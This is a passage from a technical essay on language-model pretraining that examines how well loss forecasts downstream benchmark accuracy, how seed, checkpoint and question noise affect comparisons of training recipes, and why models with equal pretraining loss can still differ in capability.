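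To be right 95% of the time about a gap of 0.01 nats, the developer would need to cut the forecast error for each model to about 0.004 nats. That is a third of the typical error of the best-tuned law above.

Two designs are easier to compare when their forecast errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the forecasts rank the designs correctly about 87% of the time, even though each forecast is as far off as before. Developers can try to make the errors correlated by using the same text, model sizes and tuning effort for both designs, but the difficulty of tuning post-norm shows that they can't assume this will work.

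### What happens in the second step

If both models share one loss-to-accuracy curve, and accuracy always rises as loss falls, the second step of the forecast can make both scores wrong by many points, but the model with the lower forecast loss still gets the higher forecast score.

The predicted order of two models can change if each needs its own curve relating loss to accuracy, as models trained on different data do. At the steepest point of the invented four-option test described earlier, a loss gap of 0.01 nats corresponds to 0.75 percentage points of accuracy, and a forecast error of 0.02 nats corresponds to 1.5 points. If each model's curve adds an independent error of 1 point, the chance of ranking the models correctly falls from 64% to 62%. The drop is small because the loss forecasts were already poor. Even if the developer knew both losses exactly, the errors in the curves would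 limit the chance to about 70%.

Bhagia and colleagues used their ladder of small models to measure how the errors combine in practice. The table gives relative errors for the 7-billion-parameter model, the smaller of the two whose scores they forecast. The middle column shows the curve's error when they gave it the model's actual task loss instead of the forecast loss.

| Test | Forecast of task loss | Accuracy from actual task loss | Accuracy from forecast task loss |
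|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

On ARC-Challenge, the forecast loss was too high and the curve then gave too low an accuracy for that loss, so both errors lowered the forecast accuracy. On Social IQa, the two errors partly cancelled, so the final forecast was better than the error in either step alone would suggest.

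The forecasts for both large models were within about two percentage points on only the first four tests in the table. On the other four, the average absolute error was 6.9 points. Errors this large would not necessarily lead to a wrong choice between models. On ARC-Challenge, the forecasts for the two large models were too low by 16.9% and 17.5% in relative terms, so most of the error would cancel in a comparison. But both forecasts came from the same small models. Two data recipes would each need their own small models, so the errors would have less in common.

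Bhagia and colleagues also looked for a way to identify unreliable tests in advance. They measured how much the task loss of the largest of their small models, with 1.3 billion parameters, fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints. The standard deviation ranged from 0.09% of the loss on HellaSwag to 1.76% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Across ten tests, the absolute standard deviation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the loss-to-accuracy curve for the 7-billion-parameter model.

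That result depends heavily on Winogrande, a test of whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Winogrande had both the largest fluctuation and by far the largest error, and Bhagia and colleagues had left it out of their main eight tests. Across the other nine tests, the correlation is only about 0.33. Checkpoint noise may still be a useful warning about very noisy tests, but it is little help in predicting which of the others will be hard to forecast.

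Using loss on C4 text as the intermediate measure, instead of task loss, did not solve the problem either. The error on ARC-Challenge for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 16.9% to 1.4%, but the error rose from 1.4% to 4.5% on HellaSwag and from 2.0% to 6.2% on Social IQa.

### Skipping the loss

If errors build up over two steps, a developer could try to forecast accuracy in one. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, at Apple, make this case in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, they fit

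−log Q = A/C^α

C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. On multiple-choice tests, Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. Suppose A/C^α is 1 on a four-option test and α is 0.2. Then Q is 0.37 and accuracy is about 53%. With ten times the compute, Q rises to 0.53 and accuracy to about 65%.

Krajewski and colleagues ran experiments on 12 tests, using models with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted each method to runs below a compute limit and forecast the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The direct law had an average relative error of 1.96%, against 6.35% for two-step prediction with a logistic curve and 6.67% with a straight line. The direct law missed by 1.5 percentage points on average, and the logistic version by 4.7. They attribute the difference to errors in the loss forecast that the second step amplifies.

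The comparison covers fewer tests than it appears to. The figure of 1.96% matches the direct law's average error on just five of the paper's 12 tests (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag), all of them multiple-choice. The same law's average error over all 12 is 4.72%. It did much worse on some of the tests where a model has to write its own answer, with errors of 9.7% on the math problems in GSM8K and 13.4% on the programming test LBPP.

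It is also uncertain whether compounding errors explain the difference. Krajewski and colleagues say the two-step methods often fit the smaller runs better than the direct law but extrapolate worse, as they might if errors compounded. But in their averages, both two-step methods fit the smaller runs worse. Some of the difference may therefore come from a poorly fitting curve, which would cause errors even if the loss forecast were perfect.

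Removing a step doesn't guarantee a better forecast either. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, with a different formula, the average error was more than 30 points. They also extrapolated much further than the Apple study, to models with roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of their most expensive small run. The Apple results support direct fitting over a modest range on multiple-choice tests, but they don't show that it would work better over the larger range in the ladder study.

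An average error of 1.5 points is large when models are close. If the errors are normal and independent, and the true difference in accuracy is 0.75 points, two direct forecasts would be in the right order about 61% of the time. Errors shared by both forecasts could raise that figure, as they can for loss. Krajewski and colleagues report average errors but no calibrated prediction intervals. A developer would need those intervals to judge whether the difference between two forecasts is meaningful.

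## How noise in test scores hides a small loss gap

A developer can usually measure a loss gap of 0.01 nats between two models reliably, because seed noise in the loss is only about a tenth of that. Test scores are much noisier. A gap of 0.01 nats may change accuracy by only a third of a percentage point, while two runs of the same recipe can differ by a full point. The model with lower loss may therefore score lower on the test, even if loss predicts ability perfectly.

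### Questions, seeds and checkpoints

A test has a limited number of questions. Suppose a model gets a share p of N questions right, and the questions are a random sample of all those the test could have included. The standard error of the score is then

√(p(1 − p)/N)

ARC-Challenge has about 1,165 questions, so a score of 40% has a standard error of 1.4 points. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so a score of 70% has a standard error of 0.5 points.

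As with loss measured on a shared text, much of this error cancels if both models answer the same questions. The remaining error comes from questions that only one model gets right. If these are a fraction q of the test's N questions, and the two scores are close, the standard error of the difference is about √(q/N). With q at 20%, that is 1.3 points on ARC-Challenge, compared with 2.0 points if each model had answered a different set of 1,165 questions.

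*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows this effect with two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. On a test of 500 programming tasks, the difference between their scores looked meaningless when Wang ignored which tasks each model had solved. When Wang compared the models task by task, the same difference was 1.7 standard errors, close to the usual threshold for significance.

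Seed noise comes from differences in initial parameters and data order between training runs. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) varied both across ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On two science tests, models of the same size agreed only moderately about individual answers. Their Cohen's kappa was about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If models choose each of a test's four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same option on about 62% of questions.

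Overall accuracy varied much less because most of these disagreements canceled out. They cancel less completely on a short test, which is one reason short tests tend to have more seed noise. Van der Wal and colleagues also found two outliers among the fifty runs, both at the largest model size and with sudden spikes in training loss. A normal distribution may therefore understate how often a run goes unusually badly.

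Checkpoint noise is the variation in score between checkpoints of a single training run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that the ARC-Challenge accuracy of models with a billion parameters varied within a 1.7-point range over the last 30 checkpoints of training. Stopping slightly earlier or later could therefore change the reported score noticeably, even though the model is essentially the same.

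### Measurements from repeated runs

For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the random seed for the initial parameters. The table gives the average accuracy of the ten final checkpoints, the standard deviation between them, and the standard error from the choice of questions. The standard error is the paper's 95% margin divided by 1.96.

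| Test | Questions | Accuracy | Standard error from questions (points) | Standard deviation between seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 76.9% | 1.02 | 0.39 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 46.7% | 1.13 | 0.51 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7% | 1.40 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 11.9% | 2.03 | 1.75 |
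| COPA (causes and effects) | 100 | 78.8% | 4.23 | 2.04 |

Seed noise on ARC-Challenge was about seven times as large as on HellaSwag. The number of questions explains only part of this, since a test with nine times as many questions would have a third of the noise, all else equal. MMLU is the longest test in the table but has four times the seed noise of HellaSwag. The models were close to guessing on MMLU, and a guessing model may favour one answer letter across many questions, so its lucky and unlucky answers don't offset each other.

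Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the true value for ARC-Challenge could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6 points. The HellaSwag figure may be somewhat low by chance, because the standard deviation between seeds averaged 0.21 points over all the checkpoints Madaan and colleagues saved, nearly twice the value at the end of training.

These figures also leave out noise from data order, since all ten models saw the training text in the same order. To study the effects of initial parameters and data order separately, Heineman and colleagues trained twenty models with a billion parameters each, ten with different initial parameters and ten with different data orders. They averaged each run's scores over its last 20 checkpoints before comparing runs, to remove most of the checkpoint noise.

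Tests with more checkpoint noise also tended to have more run-to-run noise, both from initialization and from data order. Across tests, checkpoint noise explained 82% of the variation in initialization noise and 86% in data-order noise. A developer with only one training run can therefore use its last checkpoints to find out which tests are noisy. The checkpoints won't show exactly how much scores would vary between runs, though, because two kinds of noise can be strongly correlated and still differ in size.

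Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model eight times on 100 billion tokens and found similar variation. Accuracy on some tests varied by 2 to 4 points. If that is the gap between the best and worst of the eight runs, it suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.4 points, in line with the ARC-Challenge result. Accuracy still varied substantially when Allen-Zhu fixed the data order and changed only the initial parameters. HellaSwag accuracy was again relatively stable.

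Larger models' scores are noisy too. Heineman and colleagues report that the standard deviation of ARC-Challenge scores across checkpoints was 2.1% of the score for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.4% for models with 7, 13 and 32 billion. For a model that scores 80%, 1.4% of the score is about 1.1 percentage points.

### Which noise matters when comparing two recipes

To tell which of two recipes will usually score higher on a particular test, a developer needs to know how much scores vary between complete training runs. Madaan and colleagues make this argument for comparing data mixtures. Repeating a recipe with new seeds measures that variation. They took only the final score from each run, so the 0.87 points already includes checkpoint noise, and adding it again would count it twice.

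Wang objects that studies of this kind ignore the choice of questions. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model always gave the same answer to the same question, a different set of 100 questions might reverse their order. Repeated training runs can't reveal this, because every run is tested on the same questions.

Noise from the choice of questions matters if the developer wants to draw a conclusion about science questions beyond those in ARC-Challenge. But models trained with similar recipes will tend to struggle with the same questions, so most of the 1.4-point standard error in the table would cancel in a comparison of their scores. On tests where a model writes out its answer, Wang usually found that the remaining noise from the choice of questions was smaller than the noise from a model's varying answers. If it were half as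 large, including it would raise the total noise by only 12%. The proportion may differ for training seeds and multiple-choice tests, which those results mostly don't cover.

A recipe that selects training documents at random also adds noise of its own. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) measures this noise in models trained on random selections from FineWeb-Edu. At 1.3 billion parameters, the standard deviation of the average score was 0.26 points across selections and 0.41 across training seeds. At 3.3 billion, it was 0.45 across selections and 0.09 across seeds. Each figure comes from only three runs, but selection noise is clearly not negligible.

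### How many points a loss gap is worth

To compare a loss gap with this noise, a developer has to convert the gap into points of accuracy. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a difference of 0.05 nats corresponds to only 1 to 2 points of mean accuracy over five tests, or 20 to 40 points per nat, with a midpoint of 30. This is one estimate, from models with 150 million parameters that trained for many passes over the same 75 million tokens. The study tried to reduce overfitting by altering the training examples, for instance by replacing some tokens at random or reversing the text.

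Judging by their scores, 30 points per nat is probably too high. The model with the lowest loss was 0.208 nats below the baseline but only 1.9 points more accurate on average, or about 9 points per nat. COPA, which has only 100 questions, accounts for 1.6 of those 1.9 points. Two of the models had losses of 3.909 and 3.910, and the one with the lower loss had a mean accuracy 1.3 points worse (41.2% versus 42.5%).

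However, the fits by Gadre and colleagues imply about 27 points per nat for their 6.9-billion-parameter RedPajama model, which is much closer in size to the models that Madaan and colleagues trained. A rate of 30 is therefore reasonable for an illustration, though the curve for a single test can be much steeper or flatter than an average curve.

### The chance of getting the order right

Suppose a developer trains each of two recipes once and picks the one with the higher score. If the true difference in accuracy is d, and each score varies independently and normally with a standard deviation of s, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2·s. The chance of picking the better recipe is

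P(correct order) = Φ(d / (√2·s))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At a rate of 30 points per nat, a loss gap of 0.01 nats gives d = 0.3 points. On ARC-Challenge, s = 0.87, so

P = Φ(0.3 / 1.23) = Φ(0.24) ≈ 60%

On HellaSwag, s = 0.12, and the chance is Φ(1.77), or about 96%.

The rate in this example comes from models with 150 million parameters, and the seed noise comes from models with 7 billion. The rate is for mean accuracy, but the example applies it to individual tests. The last column gives how many runs of each recipe the developer would need to detect the difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

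| Test | Correct order, gap of 0.01 nats | Correct order, gap of 0.05 nats | Runs per recipe to detect a gap of 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 96% | almost 100% | 3 |
| PIQA | 71% | almost 100% | 27 |
| Social IQa | 66% | 98% | 45 |
| ARC-Challenge | 60% | 89% | 132 |
| COPA | 54% | 70% | 726 |

ARC-Challenge scores put the models in the correct order only slightly more often than a coin toss would, and this result doesn't depend much on the assumptions. If the true standard deviation is anywhere between 0.6 and 1.6 points, the chance of a correct order is between 55% and 64%. It is 57% if data order adds as much noise as initialization does, and 53% if accuracy changes by 9 points per nat of loss instead of 30.

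The HellaSwag result is less robust. The chance of ordering the models correctly falls to 84% with the average standard deviation of 0.21 points. It is 70% with the original standard deviation if accuracy changes by 9 points per nat. A test with low seed noise can also be hard to forecast, as Gadre and colleagues' forecasts for HellaSwag were among their worst.

The formula also assumes that the noise in the two scores is independent. If the scores have a positive correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their difference falls to s·√(2(1 − ρ)). Using the same seed for both recipes may correlate their scores in this way. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares 3-billion-parameter models trained with and without an early phase on artificial bracket sequences, using three seeds. The average score without the early phase was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5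 points, and adding the phase raised it by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. These gains varied about a third as much as they would have if the paired runs had been independent, although three seeds are too few to rule out chance. Recipes with entirely different text can't share a data order, so using the same seed would probably help them less.

### How many runs it would take

Averaging over n runs of each recipe reduces the noise by a factor of √n. To detect a difference of d with 80% power at the 5% level, the developer needs about

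n = 2s²(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

runs of each recipe. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 0.3 points on ARC-Challenge, the result is 132 runs per recipe, or 264 runs in total.

Picking the better recipe takes fewer runs than showing that the difference is statistically significant. A developer who chose the recipe with the higher average would be right 95% of the time with about 46 runs of each, which is still far more than anyone would normally pay for. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the loss gap, so detecting a statistically significant difference takes only five to six runs per recipe when the gap is 0.05 nats, a twenty-fifth as many as when it is 0.01.

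Developers repeat a run a few times at most. Agrusa and colleagues used the gap between the highest and lowest scores in their three repeated runs as the noise tolerance for each test. This check is sensible but not strict, because single runs of two equally good recipes would differ by more than the average such gap about 23% of the time. A developer who looked at ten tests would expect about two false alarms.

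An average over many tests is less noisy than most single tests. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a model with 1.6 billion parameters that had completed 90% of its training, and finished the training three times on different text. Across the three runs, the standard deviation was 0.4 points on ARC-Challenge and 0.1 points for the average of ten tests. If noise on the ten tests were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.16 points, so averaging would account for most of the reduction.

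If two models truly differed by 0.3 points, a standard deviation of 0.1 points would give a 98% chance of ordering them correctly. But these three runs shared most of their training, so they understate the noise between complete runs. The three complete runs with 3 billion parameters described above had a standard deviation of 0.25 points in average score, which lowers the chance to 80%. The standard deviation of 0.41 points for random selections from FineWeb-Edu lowers it to 70%.

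Some evidence suggests that loss and accuracy agree once the noise is low enough. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) tests different batch sizes for models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on individual tests varied considerably between checkpoints, especially for small models. Yet when one batch size clearly gave the best test results, it was close to the one with the lowest validation loss. This supports the noise explanation for batch size, but it is weak evidence about pairs of models whose losses are almost equal.

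### The flat ends of the curve

The examples so far assume that accuracy changes by a fixed 30 points per nat of loss. The logistic curve is flatter near the guessing level and near the ceiling, so the same loss gap produces a smaller accuracy difference there, while the seed noise may be just as large.

The table uses the invented four-option test from earlier and assumes seed noise of 0.87 points throughout.

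| Position on the curve | Accuracy | Value of a 0.01-nat gap (points) | Chance of correct order | Runs per recipe to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 62.5% | 0.75 | 73% | 21 |
| Loss 0.5 nats higher | 33.9% | 0.31 | 60% | 120 |
| Loss 1 nat higher | 26.3% | 0.05 | 52% | about 4,200 |

Real models are often on the lower flat part. Van der Wal and colleagues found that all their models scored close to guessing on ARC-Challenge and several other tests, even though the largest had 29 times as many parameters as the smallest. The models that Chen and colleagues trained scored between 25.1% and 26.2% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%. We would expect models that close to guessing to gain few points per nat, as these did.

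MMLU shows the same problem within a single training run. Madaan and colleagues measured how consistently scores rose from one checkpoint to the next, on a scale where 1 means that every later checkpoint scored higher than every earlier one and 0 means no trend. HellaSwag scored 0.99 and MMLU 0.09, so MMLU accuracy had almost no upward trend, even though loss normally falls throughout a run like this. A larger model, with 13 billion parameters, suddenly improved on MMLU after about 800 billion tokens. Before that point, any difference between two models' MMLU scores would have been mostly noise.

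Close models are also hard to rank near the top of the accuracy range, though less so than near the guessing level. A model that gets nearly everything right has few answers that can change between runs, so noise falls along with the slope. If answers vary independently, noise is roughly proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is accuracy. On the invented test, as accuracy rises from 91% to almost 99%, the accuracy difference produced by a given loss gap shrinks about sixfold but the noise shrinks only about 2.5-fold, so the order of two close models becomes harder to determine. Near the guessing level, the noise hardly shrinks at all because a guessing model still gets some questions right by luck.

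### Can noise explain the Mamba and Llama results?

The reversals that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found between Mamba and Llama were in test loss, not accuracy, so the standard deviations above don't apply to them directly. Test loss is usually steadier than accuracy, because a small change in probability changes the loss only slightly but can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Bhagia and colleagues measured checkpoint noise in task loss of at most 1.76% of the loss, which gives a rough idea of the noise in test loss.

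If each of five tests varied independently by that much, the difference between two models' average test losses would have a standard deviation of about 1.1%. Noise could plausibly account for the two pairs where the model with the lower pretraining loss had the higher test loss, since the test losses in those pairs differed by about 1% and 2%.

Noise is a less convincing explanation for the models trained on FineWeb-Edu. In both pairs, Mamba's test loss was about 4% lower at the same pretraining loss, which is more than three times the estimated standard deviation. Noise can explain this only if seed noise in these models was much larger than the checkpoint noise that Bhagia and colleagues measured.

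## The view that loss leaves out something that matters

Mamba and Llama models with equal pretraining loss got different test results. If noise does not explain this, the models must differ in some real way that the loss does not measure. On this view, two models could have exactly the same loss, averaged over unlimited text, and one could still be better at arithmetic or learn more from further training.

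### Skills that depend on few tokens

Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with any one test. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation. If a model improves by one nat on these tokens and stays the same on the others, its average loss falls by

0.001 × 1 = 0.001 nats

An improvement of one nat multiplies the probability of the right token by about 2.7, for example from 0.30 to 0.82. A model that sampled its answers from its own probabilities would then get 82% of the calculations right instead of 30%. Yet its average loss would fall by no more than the typical random difference between two runs of the same recipe, judging by the repeated runs of Agrusa and colleagues. If the model also gave each of the other tokens 0.1% less probability, its average loss would not change.

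Large loss gaps are more informative by the same arithmetic. Suppose no token can improve by more than 10 nats, the gain from raising its probability from 1 in 22,000 to certainty. A gap of 0.5 nats must then come from at least 5% of tokens, which is too many for one narrow skill, while a gap of 0.01 nats could come from 0.1% of them.

### How far predictions can stray from the truth

Another argument concerns the probabilities a model gives to all possible next tokens. Let ε be the model's excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds an ideal predictor's. This excess equals the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true next-token probabilities to the model's. KL divergence is a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions.

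Total variation distance is an easier measure to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of tokens. Pinsker's inequality relates the two measures:

total variation distance ≤ √(KL divergence / 2)

This bound holds after each stretch of text. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so the average distance over a whole text is at most √(ε/2). For an excess loss ε of 0.02 nats, the limit is √0.01, or 0.1.

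An error of 0.1 in a predicted probability can change a model's answer. Suppose the true probabilities of two possible next words are 0.52 and 0.48. One model gives them 0.62 and 0.38, while another gives them 0.42 and 0.58. Both have an excess loss of about 0.02 nats, but only the first gives the more likely word the higher probability.

The limit also tightens slowly, because cutting the excess loss to a hundredth cuts the permitted distance only to a tenth. Real models have more than 0.02 nats of excess loss. In the Chinchilla calculation earlier, the two terms above the irreducible loss added up to 0.157 nats, which permits an average distance of 0.28 from the truth. Two models that err in opposite directions could be twice that far from each other even if their losses are equal, because ε measures how far a model is from an ideal predictor, not from another model.

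### A guarantee for text classification

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, used this kind of reasoning to prove that a model with low loss will be useful for certain tasks. One example is deciding whether a movie review is positive. A developer can add "This movie is" to the end of the review and compare the model's probabilities for words such as "good" and "boring". More generally, a linear classifier gives each word in the vocabulary a weight, multiplies the weights by the model's next-word probabilities, adds up the results and chooses the label from the sign of the total.

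Their Theorem 4.1 limits the classification loss, which measures how badly the best such classifier does:

classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε | The language model's excess loss |
| τ | The classification loss that a linear classifier could reach with the true next-word probabilities |
| B | The largest weight that this classifier gives to any word |
| γ | Roughly, the share of the pretraining text that resembles the task's text |

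The theorem assumes that the task is "natural", meaning that a classifier with weights no larger than B could do well given the true probabilities. It also assumes that the classification loss changes by no more than the classifier's output does.

The proof first uses the second assumption to show that the extra classification loss is no larger than the typical error in the classifier's output. Pinsker's inequality then limits that error after any one piece of text to B√(2 × KL divergence). Finally, the model's errors may fall mainly on the task's kind of text, which can multiply the average squared error by up to 1/γ. Saunshi and colleagues point out that if the task's text makes up a thousandth of the pretraining text, a model could have an excess loss of 1000ε there and none elsewhere.

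The theorem's limit on classification loss beyond τ is therefore proportional to √ε, so halving it requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter. The limit is very loose for realistic values. If the telling words have a combined probability of about 0.1, the classifier needs weights of about 10. With B = 10, τ = 0, γ = 1 and ε = 0.02, the theorem limits the classification loss to 2, while a classifier that ignores the review has a hinge loss of only 1. When γ = 0.001, the excess loss would have to be below 0.000005 nats for the theorem to guarantee a loss below 1.

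An upper bound allows models with equal loss to differ in downstream performance, but it does not show that any do. Saunshi and colleagues call their bound a worst case and expect real errors to be spread more evenly. If a model's errors were unrelated to the kind of text, γ would in effect be close to 1 even for a rare task.

### Equal losses produced on purpose

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for downstream differences between models with the same pretraining loss. They generated artificial text from known rules so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until the loss was close to it. The three kinds of text came from a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (a simple process that moves between unseen states), and an existing language model restricted to 2,000 common tokens. Most of the trained models were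 transformers that predicted a hidden token from the tokens on both sides of it.

To test a model on the two simplest kinds of text, Liu and colleagues kept it fixed and trained a linear classifier on its internal activations. The classifier had to recover some hidden property of a sentence, such as a symbol in its parse tree. They found three ways to change the test results while the pretraining loss stayed almost the same:

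- When they kept training after the loss had stopped falling, accuracy kept rising.
- Larger models did better than smaller ones, by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three kinds of text.
- An added training objective, designed to spoil the model for later tasks, lowered accuracy without raising the loss much.

The table shows the third result for models with 235 million parameters on the grammar text. It also includes a hypothetical "look-up table", a model whose internal activations are the list of correct probabilities.

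| Model | Pretraining loss (nats) | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table has the lowest possible loss and the worst accuracy. Some of the useful information that the ordinary model holds about a sentence must therefore be hard to extract from its predictions.

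This also limits what a developer can learn from the experiment. If two models gave identical probabilities after every piece of text, they would give identical answers to every test question, even if their activations differed. That difference would show only if someone trained the models further or trained a classifier on their activations. It still matters in practice because developers fine-tune nearly every model before release, training it further on examples of the behaviour they want.

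Liu and colleagues explain their results by flatness, or how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. They measured it by the trace of the Hessian, which sums the loss's curvatures and is lower at flatter minima. On a third grammar task, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and 55.7% accuracy, while the spoiled one had a trace of 19.3 and 50.2% accuracy. Among models of different sizes with almost equal loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

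"Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream" proves, under simplifying assumptions, that ordinary training favours flat minima. Text is never fully predictable, so each batch keeps shifting the parameters even after the average loss has reached its lowest value. These shifts slowly move the model towards flatter regions. A larger network can represent everything a smaller one can, so its flattest minimum is at least as flat as the smaller network's.

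Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that model size made a negligible difference to the relation between loss on general text and loss on test answers. The two findings can both be right, since the models in their study, like other real language models, were far from their lowest possible loss and answered the questions directly.

### Equal losses in ordinary pretraining

*Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, comes closer to normal practice. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on a mixture of web text, mathematics, code and other sources. They compared AdamW, a standard optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters), with AdamW plus a modification they call Nexus.

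The idea behind Nexus is that two models can have the same average loss for different reasons. Each source of text has its own best setting of the parameters. One model might be close to the best settings for all the sources, while another is a compromise between settings that are far apart. Chen and colleagues expected the first model to do better on new tasks. They proved this for a simplified case in which the loss on every source, plotted against the parameters, is a bowl of the same steepness a:

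expected loss on a new task = average training loss + aσ²/K

Here K is the number of sources and σ² measures how far apart the bottoms of the bowls are. The formula assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training sources.

To bring the bottoms closer together, Nexus makes a temporary copy of the model and updates the copy with a small step on each batch in turn. It then uses the copy's total movement as the gradient for the normal update. This favours parameters at which training on the different sources would change the model in similar ways. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter model as the researchers increased the size of the copy's steps.

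| Optimizer | Pretraining loss (nats) | Average loss on test answers (nats) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.606 | 1.633 | 37.1% |
| Nexus, step size 0.01 | 1.598 | 1.623 | 38.2% |
| Nexus, step size 0.04 | 1.600 | 1.612 | 39.5% |
| Nexus, step size 0.10 | 1.602 | 1.609 | 40.2% |
| Nexus, step size 0.40 | 1.622 | 1.629 | 37.7% |

In the first three Nexus rows, accuracy rises by 2 points while pretraining loss gets slightly worse. The last model's loss is 0.016 nats higher than AdamW's, yet its average accuracy is also higher. All five models used the same data and architecture, so if loss strictly determined capability, these reversals could only be noise.

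Chen and colleagues chose a step size of 0.10 for their main comparison. This gave a loss 0.004 nats lower than AdamW's, which is too little to explain the 3.2-point gain in accuracy. Switching to another optimizer, Muon, lowered the loss by 0.029 nats and raised accuracy by 2.3 points. At that rate, a drop of 0.004 nats would raise accuracy by only about 0.3 points.

Noise is a more serious objection, since the published comparison doesn't report variation between seeds. Madaan and colleagues measured seed noise of 1.75 points on HumanEval. If each of the eight tests had that much independent noise, the difference between two averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. A gain of 3.2 points would then be unlikely to be due to chance. The 1-billion-parameter models had identical losses of 1.826 and differed by 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

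The gains were also uneven across the eight tests. Accuracy rose from 44% to 59% on GSM8K, a set of math problems, and that rise accounts for more than half of the average gain. Accuracy did not change on two tests and fell by 3.2 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

Ranking all five models by average loss on test answers gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Nexus also lowered the loss on a separate collection of text by 0.012 nats, three times the change in pretraining loss. In this experiment, then, loss measured on other text captured information that the average loss over the pretraining mixture did not.

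Whether developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training may matter too. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Yano, Kiyono and colleagues compared lowering it, the usual practice, with keeping it constant. The constant rate left the loss 0.071 nats higher than the best alternative for a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.127 nats higher for an 8-billion-parameter one. Both constant-rate models also scored worse than the best alternative before fine-tuning, but they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points better after it.

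The 0.3-point difference could easily be noise, but the constant rate also did better for both model sizes when the researchers added an intermediate training stage. They found that it left the models in flatter regions, as Liu and colleagues' explanation would suggest. Because the losses were far from matched, the experiment supports a slightly different claim, that a model with clearly higher loss can be the better starting point for fine-tuning.

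Yano and colleagues also report one pair of 1-billion-parameter models with equal loss, both 0.016 nats above the best. The two models' learning rates fell to zero along differently shaped curves. Before fine-tuning, their average accuracy on seven tests differed by 2.5 points, several times the seed noise in the averages described earlier. After fine-tuning, it differed by 0.2 points.

### Models that differ only in their seed

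Two optimizers or schedules might produce different kinds of model. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, avoided this by changing only the random seed. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The training data didn't include the cities' coordinates, so the models had to infer the locations from the statements.

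Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. The fine-tuning questions involved cities either only in the Americas or only in the rest of the world. The test questions mixed the two groups, so a model needed a single consistent map to answer them.

The models' final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Always giving the most common angle would score 10%. Models with lower loss tended to be somewhat more accurate (the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.41), but loss was little use for finding the best models. Of the 27 runs with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 most accurate. The pretraining curves did not separate good seeds from bad ones at any stage.

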